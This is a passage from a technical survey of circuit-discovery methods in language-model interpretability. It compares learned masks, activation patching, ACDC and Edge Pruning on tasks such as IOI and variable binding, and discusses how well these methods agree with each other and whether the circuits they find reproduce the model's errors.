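Much of the disagreement comes from how components combine. In the table below, two heads have outputs $x$ and $y$, each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The middle columns give the model's score.

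| How the heads combine | Score | Clean | Noise $y$ | Corrupted | Denoise $y$ | Smallest matching mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x-y)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | One head |
| Both are needed (AND) | $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both heads |
| Effects add up | $x+y$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Both heads |
| $y$ opposes $x$ | $3x-y$ | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Both heads |

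In the OR case, noising either head alone changes nothing, so a noising ranking puts both at the bottom. A sparse mask has to keep one of them, so its precision against the ranking is zero, even though the head it keeps is half of a real mechanism. In the AND case, denoising either head alone changes nothing, but the mask correctly keeps both.

Conmy and colleagues built the OR gate into a one-layer transformer with two heads. ACDC removed the first head it tested and kept the other. Subnetwork probing, the mask method, also kept only one, along with several nodes that weren't needed. A gradient-based ranking found neither. Such rankings estimate the effect of a patch as

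$$(a - \tilde a)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ and $\tilde a$ are the clean and corrupted activations and $F$ is the metric. With both heads on, the number inside the ReLU is −1, and a small change in either head leaves it negative. The gradient is zero, so the estimate is too.

These results follow a general rule that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive for circuits made of such gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Noising and denoising both find all the inputs of additive gates, but only noising finds all the inputs of AND gates, and only denoising finds all the inputs of OR gates. The smallest faithful circuit contains every input of the AND and additive gates and just one input of each OR gate. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend searching in both directions. They assign edges found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising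 to OR gates, and those found by both to additive gates. This classification depends on the two searches being equally strict. If the denoising search discards more edges, for instance, some additive edges will turn up only under noising and look like parts of AND gates.

The last row of the table represents a head, $y$, that lowers the right answer's score, as IOI's negative name movers do. A pure task loss favours discarding $y$, since the score rises from 2 to 3 without it. Patching detects $y$ in either direction, but ranking components by how much the score *falls* under noising will place it last, so the ranking has to use the absolute size of the effect.

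ACDC shows the same weakness, since it removes any edge whose removal does no harm. When Conmy and colleagues ran it on the logit difference, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, along with many heads outside the circuit that had been found by hand.

### Which disagreements count against a mask

Let $F(S)$ be the score when the components in $S$ run normally and all the others take their values from the corrupted prompt. Noising a single component $d$ gives $F(\text{all but } d)$, and running the pruned model gives $F(C)$. Now imagine that noising $d$ destroys the answer, while a mask that discards $d$ still gets the answer right:

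$$F(\text{all but } d) \approx 0, \qquad F(C) \approx F(\text{all}), \qquad C \subset \text{all but } d$$

The pruned model has lost $d$ and many other components. Losing $d$ alone ruins the answer, so ablating the others must have restored the answer. This can't happen if every component only ever helps.

This could happen if the mask discarded an opposing component along with $d$, like the +4 and −4 components in the earlier example. It could also happen if ablating the other discarded components caused a kept component to compensate for $d$. In both cases, the pruned model reaches the answer differently from the intact one, which makes this the most serious kind of disagreement between the two methods. This reasoning holds only if the mask and the patching used the same prompts, metric and replacement values. If the mask was trained with average activations as replacements and the patching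 took them from corrupted prompts, that difference may explain the contradiction.

The reverse disagreement, where the mask keeps a component that has no effect under noising, is weaker evidence. The component may be one input of an OR gate. It may be unnecessary, and kept only because the size penalty was too small. Or it may affect the output only in the pruned model, as a backup name mover might.

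To rule out an idle component, the experimenter can also ablate it in the pruned model. If the score doesn't change, the component is idle. If the score falls, denoising can help distinguish a head that works in parallel with another from a dormant backup. The parallel head writes the answer in the clean run, so copying its activation into the corrupted run can restore the answer, whereas a dormant backup writes little in the clean run, so copying its activation should have little effect.

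But a real component can have no effect in either direction. If the model needs $c$ and either $a$ or $b$, noising $a$ does nothing because $b$ still works, and denoising $a$ does nothing because $c$ is still corrupted. It also helps to record the component's output in three runs: the intact model on the clean prompt, the intact model on the corrupted prompt, and the pruned model. If the first two outputs are nearly the same and the third is very different, the component does something in the pruned model that it doesn't do in the intact one, which would be good evidence of an assembled mechanism. The replacement values shift every component's output somewhat, so this component's shift should be large compared with those of the other kept components.

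Recall of the top-ranked components from noising is therefore more informative than precision. A mask should contain every component whose loss alone destroys the answer, and any omission needs an explanation. In a model with redundant heads, it is normal for the mask to also keep some components that have no effect individually.

### Subnetwork probing against hand-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues made the best-known comparison of masks with circuits found by patching. They adapted subnetwork probing by removing the trained output layer, matching the intact model's outputs by KL divergence, and using corrupted activations as replacements. They then trained masks with 32 different size penalties and measured how well the masks separated the edges of circuits found by hand from all other edges. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, as in the tests on models with known circuits.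 "Gradients" means ranking components by the gradient estimate above.

| Task | Unit | Mask | ACDC | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Edges | 0.823 | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Nodes | 0.842 | 0.880 | 0.668 |
| Greater-than | Edges | 0.806 | 0.853 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than | Nodes | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.642 |
| Docstring | Edges | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Nodes | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.881 |

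The edge scores can be unfair to subnetwork probing, which masks nodes, whereas ACDC removes individual edges. To get edges from a node mask, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two kept nodes. If the true circuit is a chain from A to B to C, a perfect node mask keeps all three nodes, and this method adds a false edge from A to C.

Scoring nodes as well as edges tests whether the mismatch between the two explains ACDC's lead over the mask. When nodes are scored, the lead shrinks on IOI and docstring but grows on greater-than. The average lead falls from 0.046 to 0.041, so the mismatch explains little of it.

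A better reason to discount ACDC's small lead is that the reference circuits also came from patching. ACDC automates the procedure that produced them, so its circuits and the reference circuits could share omissions. The reference edges are also less certain than the heads. To turn the IOI circuit into edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges. For the docstring circuit, they used connections that the original researchers had proposed but had no software to test.

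A control in the same study is stronger evidence against masks. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a two-layer model so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences, then searched it for a circuit that reproduced the original model's outputs. All the methods did much worse than on the trained model. But subnetwork probing could still reduce its loss on the scrambled model when it replaced activations with zeros, and to some extent when it used corrupted activations. The researchers conclude that subnetwork probing is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

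### How patching's settings change the reference

Patching can't settle these disagreements alone, because its results depend on choices too. The edge scores for IOI change substantially when Conmy and colleagues vary the metric or the replacement value:

| Metric | Replacement | Mask | ACDC | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Corrupted | 0.823 | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference | Corrupted | 0.707 | 0.589 | 0.836 |
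| KL divergence | Zero | 0.486 | 0.539 | 0.792 |

When the metric changes to logit difference, ACDC drops from first to last and the gradient ranking rises from last to first. On the greater-than task, the mask's score falls from 0.806 to 0.163 with zero ablation. Part of this fall is probably due to the reference circuit, which researchers found using other replacements and which may not be the right one for zero ablation.

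Patching results also depend on the corrupted prompt. For example, a head might signal only that some name repeats. If the corrupted prompt has three different names, as in Conmy and colleagues' IOI data, the signal disappears and patching the head has an effect. If the corrupted prompt repeats the other name instead, the signal is the same in both runs and patching does nothing. A mask trained with one kind of corruption and a ranking made with the other can therefore differ on this head without either being wrong.

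Gradient estimates can score every component in a few passes through the model, but they add their own errors. When a mask disagrees with them, they may be wrong about an OR gate that the mask captures correctly. Li and Subramani's two attribution methods also agreed poorly with each other on the same task. Before treating a low overlap as evidence against a mask, the experimenter should repeat the important comparisons with exact patching, in both directions, and check how well two reasonable patching rankings agree, because a mask can't be expected to match either ranking better than they match each other.

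### Masks that choose what to patch

Patching can also be part of the mask's training. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that retrieve a variable's value in simple arithmetic. They put a switch on each of the model's 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks. Here the switches select which components to *patch*, and the rest run normally. The patches apply only to each component's output at the last token.

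Each training example has an original prompt, an alternative prompt and a target answer. In one kind of example, the alternative gives the variable $x$ a different value, and patching should change the answer to the alternative's. In the other, the alternative switches between addition and subtraction, and patching should leave the original answer unchanged. Components that fetch the value of $x$ should satisfy both requirements, while components that carry the finished answer should satisfy only the first.

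The table shows accuracy on new prompts, scored only on the first digit of the answer. Training used addition and subtraction, so the multiplication columns test the selected components on an operation they weren't chosen for.

| Components patched | Value changes: add, subtract | Operation changes: add, subtract | Value changes: multiply | Operation changes: add, multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
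| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| 10, trained on value changes only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| 10, trained on both | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

The mask trained on value changes alone selected ten MLP blocks, mostly late in the model. It met its own objective better than the other mask did, but it also transferred the answer when only the operation had changed. Davies and colleagues suggest that these blocks write the computed result. The mask trained with both requirements selected nine heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP block, which is the only component the two masks share.

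So a patching experiment can change the answer exactly as intended and still identify the wrong step. A second counterfactual separated the steps because the two accounts predict different answers for it. The same problem arises when patching one component at a time, since a large effect on the output doesn't show whether the component fetched the value or passed on the result.

The multiplication results are encouraging, because a combination of components assembled specifically for addition and subtraction wouldn't be expected to work on multiplication. But Davies and colleagues didn't compare their ten components with a ranking from ordinary patching, which they left for later work. The components' high accuracy under patching is also weaker confirmation than it would be for an Edge Pruning mask, because Davies and colleagues trained their mask to produce those answers under patching.

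Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used path patching first and trained masks afterwards. Their task gives LLaMA-7B the contents of seven boxes and asks what is in one of them. They worked backwards from the output, scoring each route by the relative change in the right answer's probability:

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

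A fall from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, scores −0.5. They added the routes with the most negative scores, found 90 heads in four groups, and pruned these to 72. With every other head replaced by its average, the circuit matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. Random circuits of the same size scored zero.

They then trained masks within each group, using three kinds of alternative prompt to test for the object in the box, the box's label, and the object's position in the text.

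| Group | Heads | Selected by a mask | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers | 40 | 40 | Carry the correct object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 5 | Pass on the object's position |
| Position detectors | 20 | 14 | Find the object's position |
| Structure readers | 5 | – | No clear role in the mask tests |

Prakash and colleagues patched the selected heads on 500 new examples, repeating the test ten times with fresh samples, and the results supported the proposed roles of the first three groups. This is useful evidence about what the heads do, but it isn't an independent check of which heads matter. The masks could choose only among heads that path patching had already selected, whereas a mask trained over the whole model could have selected others.

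A learned mask might also have found heads that path patching missed. When Prakash and colleagues removed all 40 value fetchers, accuracy fell to 19% in the full model and to zero in the circuit. This gap is modest, since guessing among the seven boxes gives 14%. It is clearer for the seven position transmitters, where the full model kept 23% and the circuit 2%. They suggest that the circuit lacks some relevant heads, possibly backups. There are also signs of opposing heads, which their ranking method would exclude. A larger circuit of 175 heads, found in a fine-tuned version of the model, scored 77% in the original LLaMA-7B, 11 points above the full model.

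The 72 entries are heads at particular token positions, and they include only 67 different heads. Head 11.23, for example, appears in three groups. A mask with one switch per head can't separate a head's roles at different positions, so before computing precision, the experimenter has to merge the positions or train a mask with a switch for each head at each position.

### Gates fitted under opposite pressures

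A single sparse mask doesn't show whether a removed head was useless or harmful. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) fits two masks to separate these cases. Each head's output is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, so a closed gate amounts to zero ablation. The method first fits all the gates so that the model predicts the right text, with no penalty on gate size. From that starting point, it fits them once with a small pressure to stay open, giving $G^+$, and once with a small pressure to close, giving $G^-$.

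| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 1 | 1 | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | 0 | 0 | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 0 | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

A head is facilitating if it stays open despite pressure to close, and interfering if it closes despite pressure to stay open. This distinction improves comparisons with patching because negative heads get their own label instead of being grouped with the discarded heads.

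Comparing $G^+$ with $G^-$ doesn't solve the OR problem. If either of two heads is enough for the task, both gates can stay open in $G^+$, while $G^-$ closes one of them. The closed head then has $G^+ = 1$ and $G^- = 0$, the same values as a head that does nothing. Labeling a head "irrelevant" therefore means that the model can do the task without it, given the other heads that stayed open.

Nam and colleagues compared their scores with heads identified by patching in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For six tasks, such as giving antonyms or capitals, they used prompts with ten worked examples. They corrupted each prompt by shuffling the examples' answers, then restored one head's clean activation at a time. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean. A second set of tasks used abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB, with three patching tests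 for heads that abstract the pattern, continue it, or retrieve the missing word.

They fitted 10 masks for each of the first tasks and 20 for the pattern tasks, and gave each head its highest facilitation score across the runs. The heads identified by patching scored significantly higher than the rest in both sets of tasks ($t = 8.5$ and $t = 11.2$). Using the highest score is defensible because denoising can identify both inputs of an OR gate, while each mask keeps only one.

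But it also makes agreement easier. On a separate test of syntax with the same model, 72.8% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 in one or more of ten runs, and only 0.7% did in all ten. If most heads pass in at least one run, finding the known heads among them is a weak result. The significance tests compare average scores, so they show that the two methods are related, but they don't give precision or recall for any single mask.

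### Testing the connections between kept components

Agreement on which components matter does not show how they work together. A node mask implies that information can pass along any edge between kept nodes, while an edge mask specifies which edges to keep. Path patching can measure how much each of these edges affects the answer. Discarded edges between the same kept components make a good control. If patching them does as much damage as patching the kept edges, the mask has identified the right components but not how they are connected.

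Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give an example from a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a model can complete the name with "athan" by induction. On the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer marks "athan" as the token that came after "N". At the second "N", an induction head in the second layer attends to the marked token and copies it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads.

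The account implies one route into each of the induction head's inputs. The query comes directly from the current token, the value directly from the token to be copied, and the key through head 0.0. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupted all other routes into the two induction heads and measured how much of the heads' effect on the loss remained explained. They then added routes through any of the eight first-layer heads to those left uncorrupted. The added routes for the query and the value start and end at the same token, while those for the key start only at the token just before the one to be copied, not at earlier tokens.

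| Input | Simple routes | With added routes |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The three heads were a reasonable choice, but the simple routes between them together explain little more than a quarter of what the induction heads do. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own token, so they pass on a transformed copy of it, and the induction heads appear to use those copies too. Adding these routes improves the result considerably, though the measure is strict because it counts errors on every token and doesn't let them cancel.

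A mask that kept only the three heads would have perfect precision against the standard account, while one that also kept other first-layer heads would have lower precision, even though it would be closer to how the model works.

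## Testing the mask on inputs it was not trained on

Ablation and patching change what happens inside the model, usually on the same kind of prompt. An experimenter can also keep the mask and its ablation fixed and change the prompts. How much this reveals depends on which prompts they choose.

### Prompts that separate two mechanisms

Suppose an experimenter trains an IOI mask only on prompts that name the indirect object first, such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". Picking the name that occurs once and picking the name that occurs first would then both give the right answer every time.

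| New prompt | Name that occurs once | Name that occurs first | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anna and Paul went out, Paul gave a drink to | Anna | Anna | Anna |
| When Paul and Anna went out, Paul gave a drink to | Anna | Paul | Anna |
| Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to | Sara | Sara | Courtney |

The top two prompts are made up and shown with the answers GPT-2 small would almost certainly give. The bottom one is a real error reported by Zhang and colleagues.

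Both rules pass on "Anna and Paul", a new prompt of the same kind, and would pass on any number of similar prompts. "Paul and Anna" separates the rules, but the experimenter needs a rival rule in mind to write such a prompt. Checking whether a rule reproduces the model's errors, such as "Courtney", doesn't require a rival rule, because any mechanism that only solves the task will fail to reproduce them. Both rules fail this check, so GPT-2 small must be doing something that neither describes.

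The mask therefore has to match the intact model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Of the 100,000 IOI test prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated, GPT-2 small got 884 wrong. A program that always gave the right name would score 100% for accuracy, while a perfect copy of GPT-2 small would score 99.1%, so ranking explanations by accuracy would put the wrong one first. Overall agreement with the model isn't a much better measure, because the program would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of the prompts without reproducing any of its errors.

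### Agreement on errors

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by measuring agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. If $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat y_M$ the intact model's answer and $\hat y_C$ the circuit's, the two scores are

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y)$$

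They scored the four IOI circuits whose faithfulness swings so much with the ablation. The figures are percentages.

| Circuit | Correct answers, mean | Errors, mean | Correct answers, resample | Errors, resample | Errors, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 | 8.1 |
| Attribution patching | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 | 44.0 |
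| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 | 15.2 |

Under mean ablation, Edge Pruning's masks reproduce only 11.4% of GPT-2 small's errors. On the other 88.6% of those errors, the pruned model gives the right name. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half the errors. Resampling makes every circuit reproduce more of GPT-2 small's errors, but it also makes every circuit disagree more often with its correct answers, so part of the increase comes from the circuits making more mistakes overall.

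 The rise is largest for the hand-found circuit, at 25 points, and smallest for Edge Pruning, at 6.

The result is surprising because Edge Pruning trains its masks to match the model's whole output distribution, including its errors. But only 135 of the 13,000 training prompts were errors, and the KL loss barely increases if the answer changes when the model's probabilities are almost evenly split. If the model gives the wrong name a probability of 55% and the right one 45%, and the pruned model reverses them, the answer changes but the divergence is only 0.02. If the model gives the right name 99% and the pruned model gives it 90%, the answer stays the same but the divergence is 0.07. Matching the model's probabilities on easy prompts therefore reduces the loss more than reproducing a narrow error.

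Narrow margins alone might also explain the low agreement on errors, since a small disturbance can change the answer when the margin is narrow. To check, Zhang and colleagues matched 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers on which the model's margin was the same to within 0.1. Under mean ablation, Edge Pruning's masks agree with the model on 93.0% of these correct answers but only 11.1% of the matched errors, and they turn the rest of those errors into right answers. A merely imprecise mask would change answers in both directions at similar rates, so these masks favour the right name.

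Such a bias is consistent with these masks' inflated margins under mean ablation. But the masks reproduce only 15.2% of the model's errors even under optimal ablation, where their average margin is close to the model's.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On the docstring task, where the model gets 35% of prompts wrong, the attribution circuit reproduces 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers under mean ablation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's edges agrees with the full model on 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. But agreement is 46.7% on correct answers with margins as narrow as those of the errors, so narrow margins account for that gap. Edge Pruning's code doesn't support the docstring model, and the evidence on learned masks comes from three masks for one task.

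When a task has more than two possible answers, the circuit and the model can also both be wrong but give different answers. Zhang and colleagues count this as disagreement, and suggest separately reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on prompts the model gets wrong. A circuit that fails on the same prompts but gives different wrong answers may share the model's weaknesses without sharing the computation that determines which wrong answer the model gives.

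### Giving errors more weight

If errors are too rare to affect the loss, they can be given more weight. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ACDC rather than with a learned mask. When errors received half the total weight in the KL divergence, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0% under mean ablation, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct answers did slightly better, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

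At the error rate of the main test set, the reweighted circuit would match about 245 more of the model's errors per 100,000 prompts but about 7,600 fewer of its correct answers, so it would be worse at predicting the model overall. It also still matches fewer than half of the errors. Edge Pruning might do better because it adjusts all the edges together, whereas ACDC never restores an edge it has removed. Reweighting Edge Pruning's loss would be simple, but error agreement would then no longer be an independent check.

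Changing the replacement values was no more convincing. Using averages from prompts the model gets wrong raised error agreement on IOI, but adding a constant to the repeated name's score reproduced at least as many errors without changing the circuit.

### Restoring the heads behind the errors

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from the hand-found circuit and searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. They considered 3,574 additions, each a single head at one kind of token position, and scored them by the errors they recovered, with penalties for size and for lost agreement on correct answers. The final circuit includes 63 of these additions. On 26,000 new prompts, they raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers from 99.3% to 98.9%. The extended circuit matched 137 more of the 225 errors and 106 fewer correct answers.

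The search selected for error agreement, so some improvement was expected. Two controls show that adding heads or making the circuit less accurate doesn't fully explain it. Random extensions with the same structure reached between 17% and 41% error agreement, and a constant push towards the repeated name reached 20% with the same loss on correct answers. The extension also helped under resampling, which the search hadn't used, raising error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. On another 5,200 prompts, though, the loss on correct answers was 0.85 points, above the search's intended limit of half a point.

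Zhang and colleagues then traced how the 137 recovered errors arise. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, such as "bone", and this information changes the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. Path patching only this changed signal into the name movers of the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. When the restored heads received information about "snack" in place of the real object, the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed undid 68 of those corrections.

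A smaller group of errors involves five first-layer heads, which alter how the model represents the right name before the name movers retrieve it. The name movers then retrieve the right name less strongly, and the negative name movers, which lower its score, retrieve it more strongly. Patching in only the altered representation reproduced 35 errors.

The hand-found circuit contains many of the heads that produce the errors but lacks some of the inputs that cause them to do so. Its low error agreement therefore suggests that it is incomplete rather than false. An Edge Pruning mask with equally low error agreement could also be incomplete, or it could be a mechanism that pruning assembled and that solves the task better than the full model does. Restoring discarded edges would help distinguish these cases. If restoring a few of them made the kept components produce the model's errors, and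 restoring random edges didn't, the mask would probably be part of the real mechanism.

### Rare and common words

A mechanism for copying should work whether the words are rare or common. Makou and colleagues tested this on five language models from the Pythia family, which has public training data. The models have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model then has to produce the target word. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture that follows word frequency in the training data.

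Three searches for each of the five conditions in each model produced 75 circuits, using ACDC rather than mask training. The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average IoU of only 0.37, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were consistently bigger.

To find out whether the differences matter, Makou and colleagues took the core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found only for one band, and measured how much accuracy this gained on each band:

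$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the edges' own band}}$$

Efficiency is 0 if the added edges help only their own band and 1 if they help all bands equally. In the largest model, the added edges gained 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, for an efficiency of 0.97. The same number of random edges gained 1 point. Efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models, so edges that look specific to rare words help almost as much with common ones.

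The small advantage on the edges' own band was statistically significant in every model with resampling but not with mean ablation. It also vanished with zero ablation, though this is weak evidence because most of the circuits barely worked with zeros.

Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, while circuits for more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The lower score alone doesn't show that rare words need another mechanism, because the circuits for rarer words have an advantage: they are larger and contain a greater share of the other circuits' edges than the reverse. Masks should therefore be similar in size before an experimenter interprets a one-sided failure. On subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rare words weren't systematically larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The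 band-specific edges still transferred well on that task, with efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99.

#### Swapping states between prompts

Makou and colleagues also tested the intact models by replacing the residual stream at the last token with its value from another prompt and checking whether the model then produced the other prompt's target. At the best layer, each of the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

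This interchange test supports a shared mechanism, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. The best layer was usually late, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, which two different mechanisms could write in the same form. Swapping states at intermediate stages of copying, as Davies and colleagues did for arithmetic, would be a stricter test.

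#### Whole components or selected edges

Transfer results also depend on how the evaluation code treats edges. When Makou and colleagues ran only the core edges, accuracy was between 12% and 62%, depending on the model, compared with 51% to 99% when they kept every outgoing edge of the components in the core. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

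Two edge masks may seem to transfer to each other under the lenient evaluation because they contain the same components, so a transfer test should keep only the selected edges.

#### A task with two real mechanisms

The near-perfect transfer would be weak evidence if the test could never fail, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, or ignore the rest of the context and look up the token in a memorised table.

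Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked that the rules used different parts of the model. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but left the table intact, while ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

| Circuits in the six models | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.79 | 0.21 |
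| Accuracy on the other circuit's test prompts, relative to its own for the same rule | 0.999 | – |
| Accuracy on the other rule | – | 58% |
| Transfer efficiency | – | −0.06 |

The test compares each rule's answer against the other's, so 58% is close to guessing. Parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. Transfer can therefore fail when the mechanisms differ, which makes the successful transfer across frequency bands more meaningful.

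But the two rules are easy to tell apart, since one depends mainly on attention heads and the other on MLPs. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't show whether the test would detect competing mechanisms in a pretrained model. The test could miss two mechanisms that share most of their heads and differ at a few token positions, because ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions at once. Most learned masks have the same limitation. Makou and colleagues leave a replication with mask training to future work.

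### Learned masks on related tasks

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. They then trained a separate mask over the model's neurons for each operation. Each switch in a mask is $\sigma(\beta s)$, with no random noise, where $s$ is trainable and $\beta$ grows during training until the smooth curve is almost a step. They replaced the discarded activations with averages.

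They score faithfulness from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the circuit's output distribution is identical to the model's. Tested on the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64. That looks like partial transfer, but the two tasks often require the same symbols in the same places:

| Task | Output for B1 Z1 V1 I1 W1 |
|---|---|
| Copy | B1 Z1 V1 I1 W1 |
| Swap | W1 Z1 V1 I1 B1 |

Three of the five symbols are the same in both answers, so a circuit that only copies gets most of the string right. On the positions where the answers differ, the copy circuit scored 0.01. The 0.64 score came almost entirely from prompts and positions where the two operations give the same result.

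The copy circuit's failure to swap doesn't count against it, since nobody claims that it contains a swapping mechanism. If it could swap, it would contain more than copying needs. Testing the other circuits on copying is more informative. The repeat circuit, which outputs the string twice on its own task, copies with 90% accuracy, and the echo circuit, which adds an extra final symbol, copies with 83%. The reverse circuit never copies correctly. These results fit the idea that some operations build on copying. The copy circuit's neurons are also largely contained in the other circuits.

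The replacement values make these results harder to interpret, however. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the copy circuit on swap prompts, they still used averages from copy prompts to replace the discarded neurons' activations. Every copy prompt contains the word "copy", so those averages may still carry that signal through the network, which could partly explain why the circuit doesn't swap. Repeating the test with averages from swap prompts, or from all ten tasks together, would show how much the kept neurons contribute.

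Mondorf and colleagues also combined the masks for the repeat and reverse circuits. The resulting circuit, which contains every neuron from either one, performed the echo task with 78% accuracy, although neither circuit could do so alone. They take this as a sign of modularity. The result also shows that a set of components can have an ability that its parts lack and that no search selected for. Since the intact model can echo too, the next step would be to check whether the combined circuit includes the echo circuit's neurons or performs the task without them.

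### The same task in two prompt formats

The best evidence on learned masks in a larger model comes from Bhaskar and colleagues, who used Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B for the task of evaluating Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They learned one mask on prompts with an instruction and another on few-shot prompts, which show three solved examples first. They then tested each mask, and the 653 edges the two share, in both formats. They measured agreement, which is how often a circuit gives the full model's answer.

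| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Agreement, instruction | Agreement, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction mask | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| Few-shot mask | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Shared edges | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% | 79.8% | 72.5% |

Each mask works fairly well in the other format, and the two masks share far more edges than chance would produce. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism accounts for much of the performance in both formats, but that each format needs additional components. On few-shot prompts, the instruction mask scores almost 13 points below the few-shot mask, which supports the second point.

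If every answer is either True or False, these figures also imply that the instruction mask reproduces about 80% of the model's errors on instruction prompts, and the few-shot mask about 69% on few-shot prompts. In the other format, the instruction mask reproduces about 71% and the few-shot mask about 74%. So although Edge Pruning's masks correct the model's mistakes on IOI, they do not necessarily do so on other tasks. One likely reason is that CodeLlama makes errors on 11% to 18% of the prompts, so its errors influence the loss more than GPT-2 small's rare errors do.

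The replacement values may make this transfer look better than it is. The corrupted partner of a few-shot prompt presumably has the same format, so the discarded edges can still carry whatever the model computes from the solved examples. In the string experiment, the discarded neurons instead supplied values from the old task, which made transfer harder. An experimenter who changes the prompts has to decide whether to change the replacement values too. Trying both shows how much the result depends on that choice.

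### When the model changes mechanism

A mask can fail on new inputs because it never captured the real mechanism, or because the model uses a different mechanism for those inputs. Models do sometimes switch mechanisms. Makou and colleagues review work in which circuits for individual IOI prompts fall into families according to the sentence template, and other work in which models produce similar repetitions through different internal computations. When a mask fails to transfer, distinguishing between the two explanations therefore requires further tests on the intact model.

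The experimenter should first check that the intact model can do the task on the new inputs. Makou and colleagues tried a version of their copying task in which the target came before the five words instead of after them. The intact Pythia-160m scored 0% on this version, so a failure by the circuit would not have been evidence against it.

If the model can do the task, the experimenter can remove the kept components from it on both kinds of prompt. Suppose a mask works on statements but not on questions:

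| Removing the kept components | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Destroys the answer on statements and questions | The model uses them for both, and the mask lacks something that questions need |
| Destroys the answer on statements only | The model handles questions differently |
| Changes little on either | The mask is false, or other components compensate |

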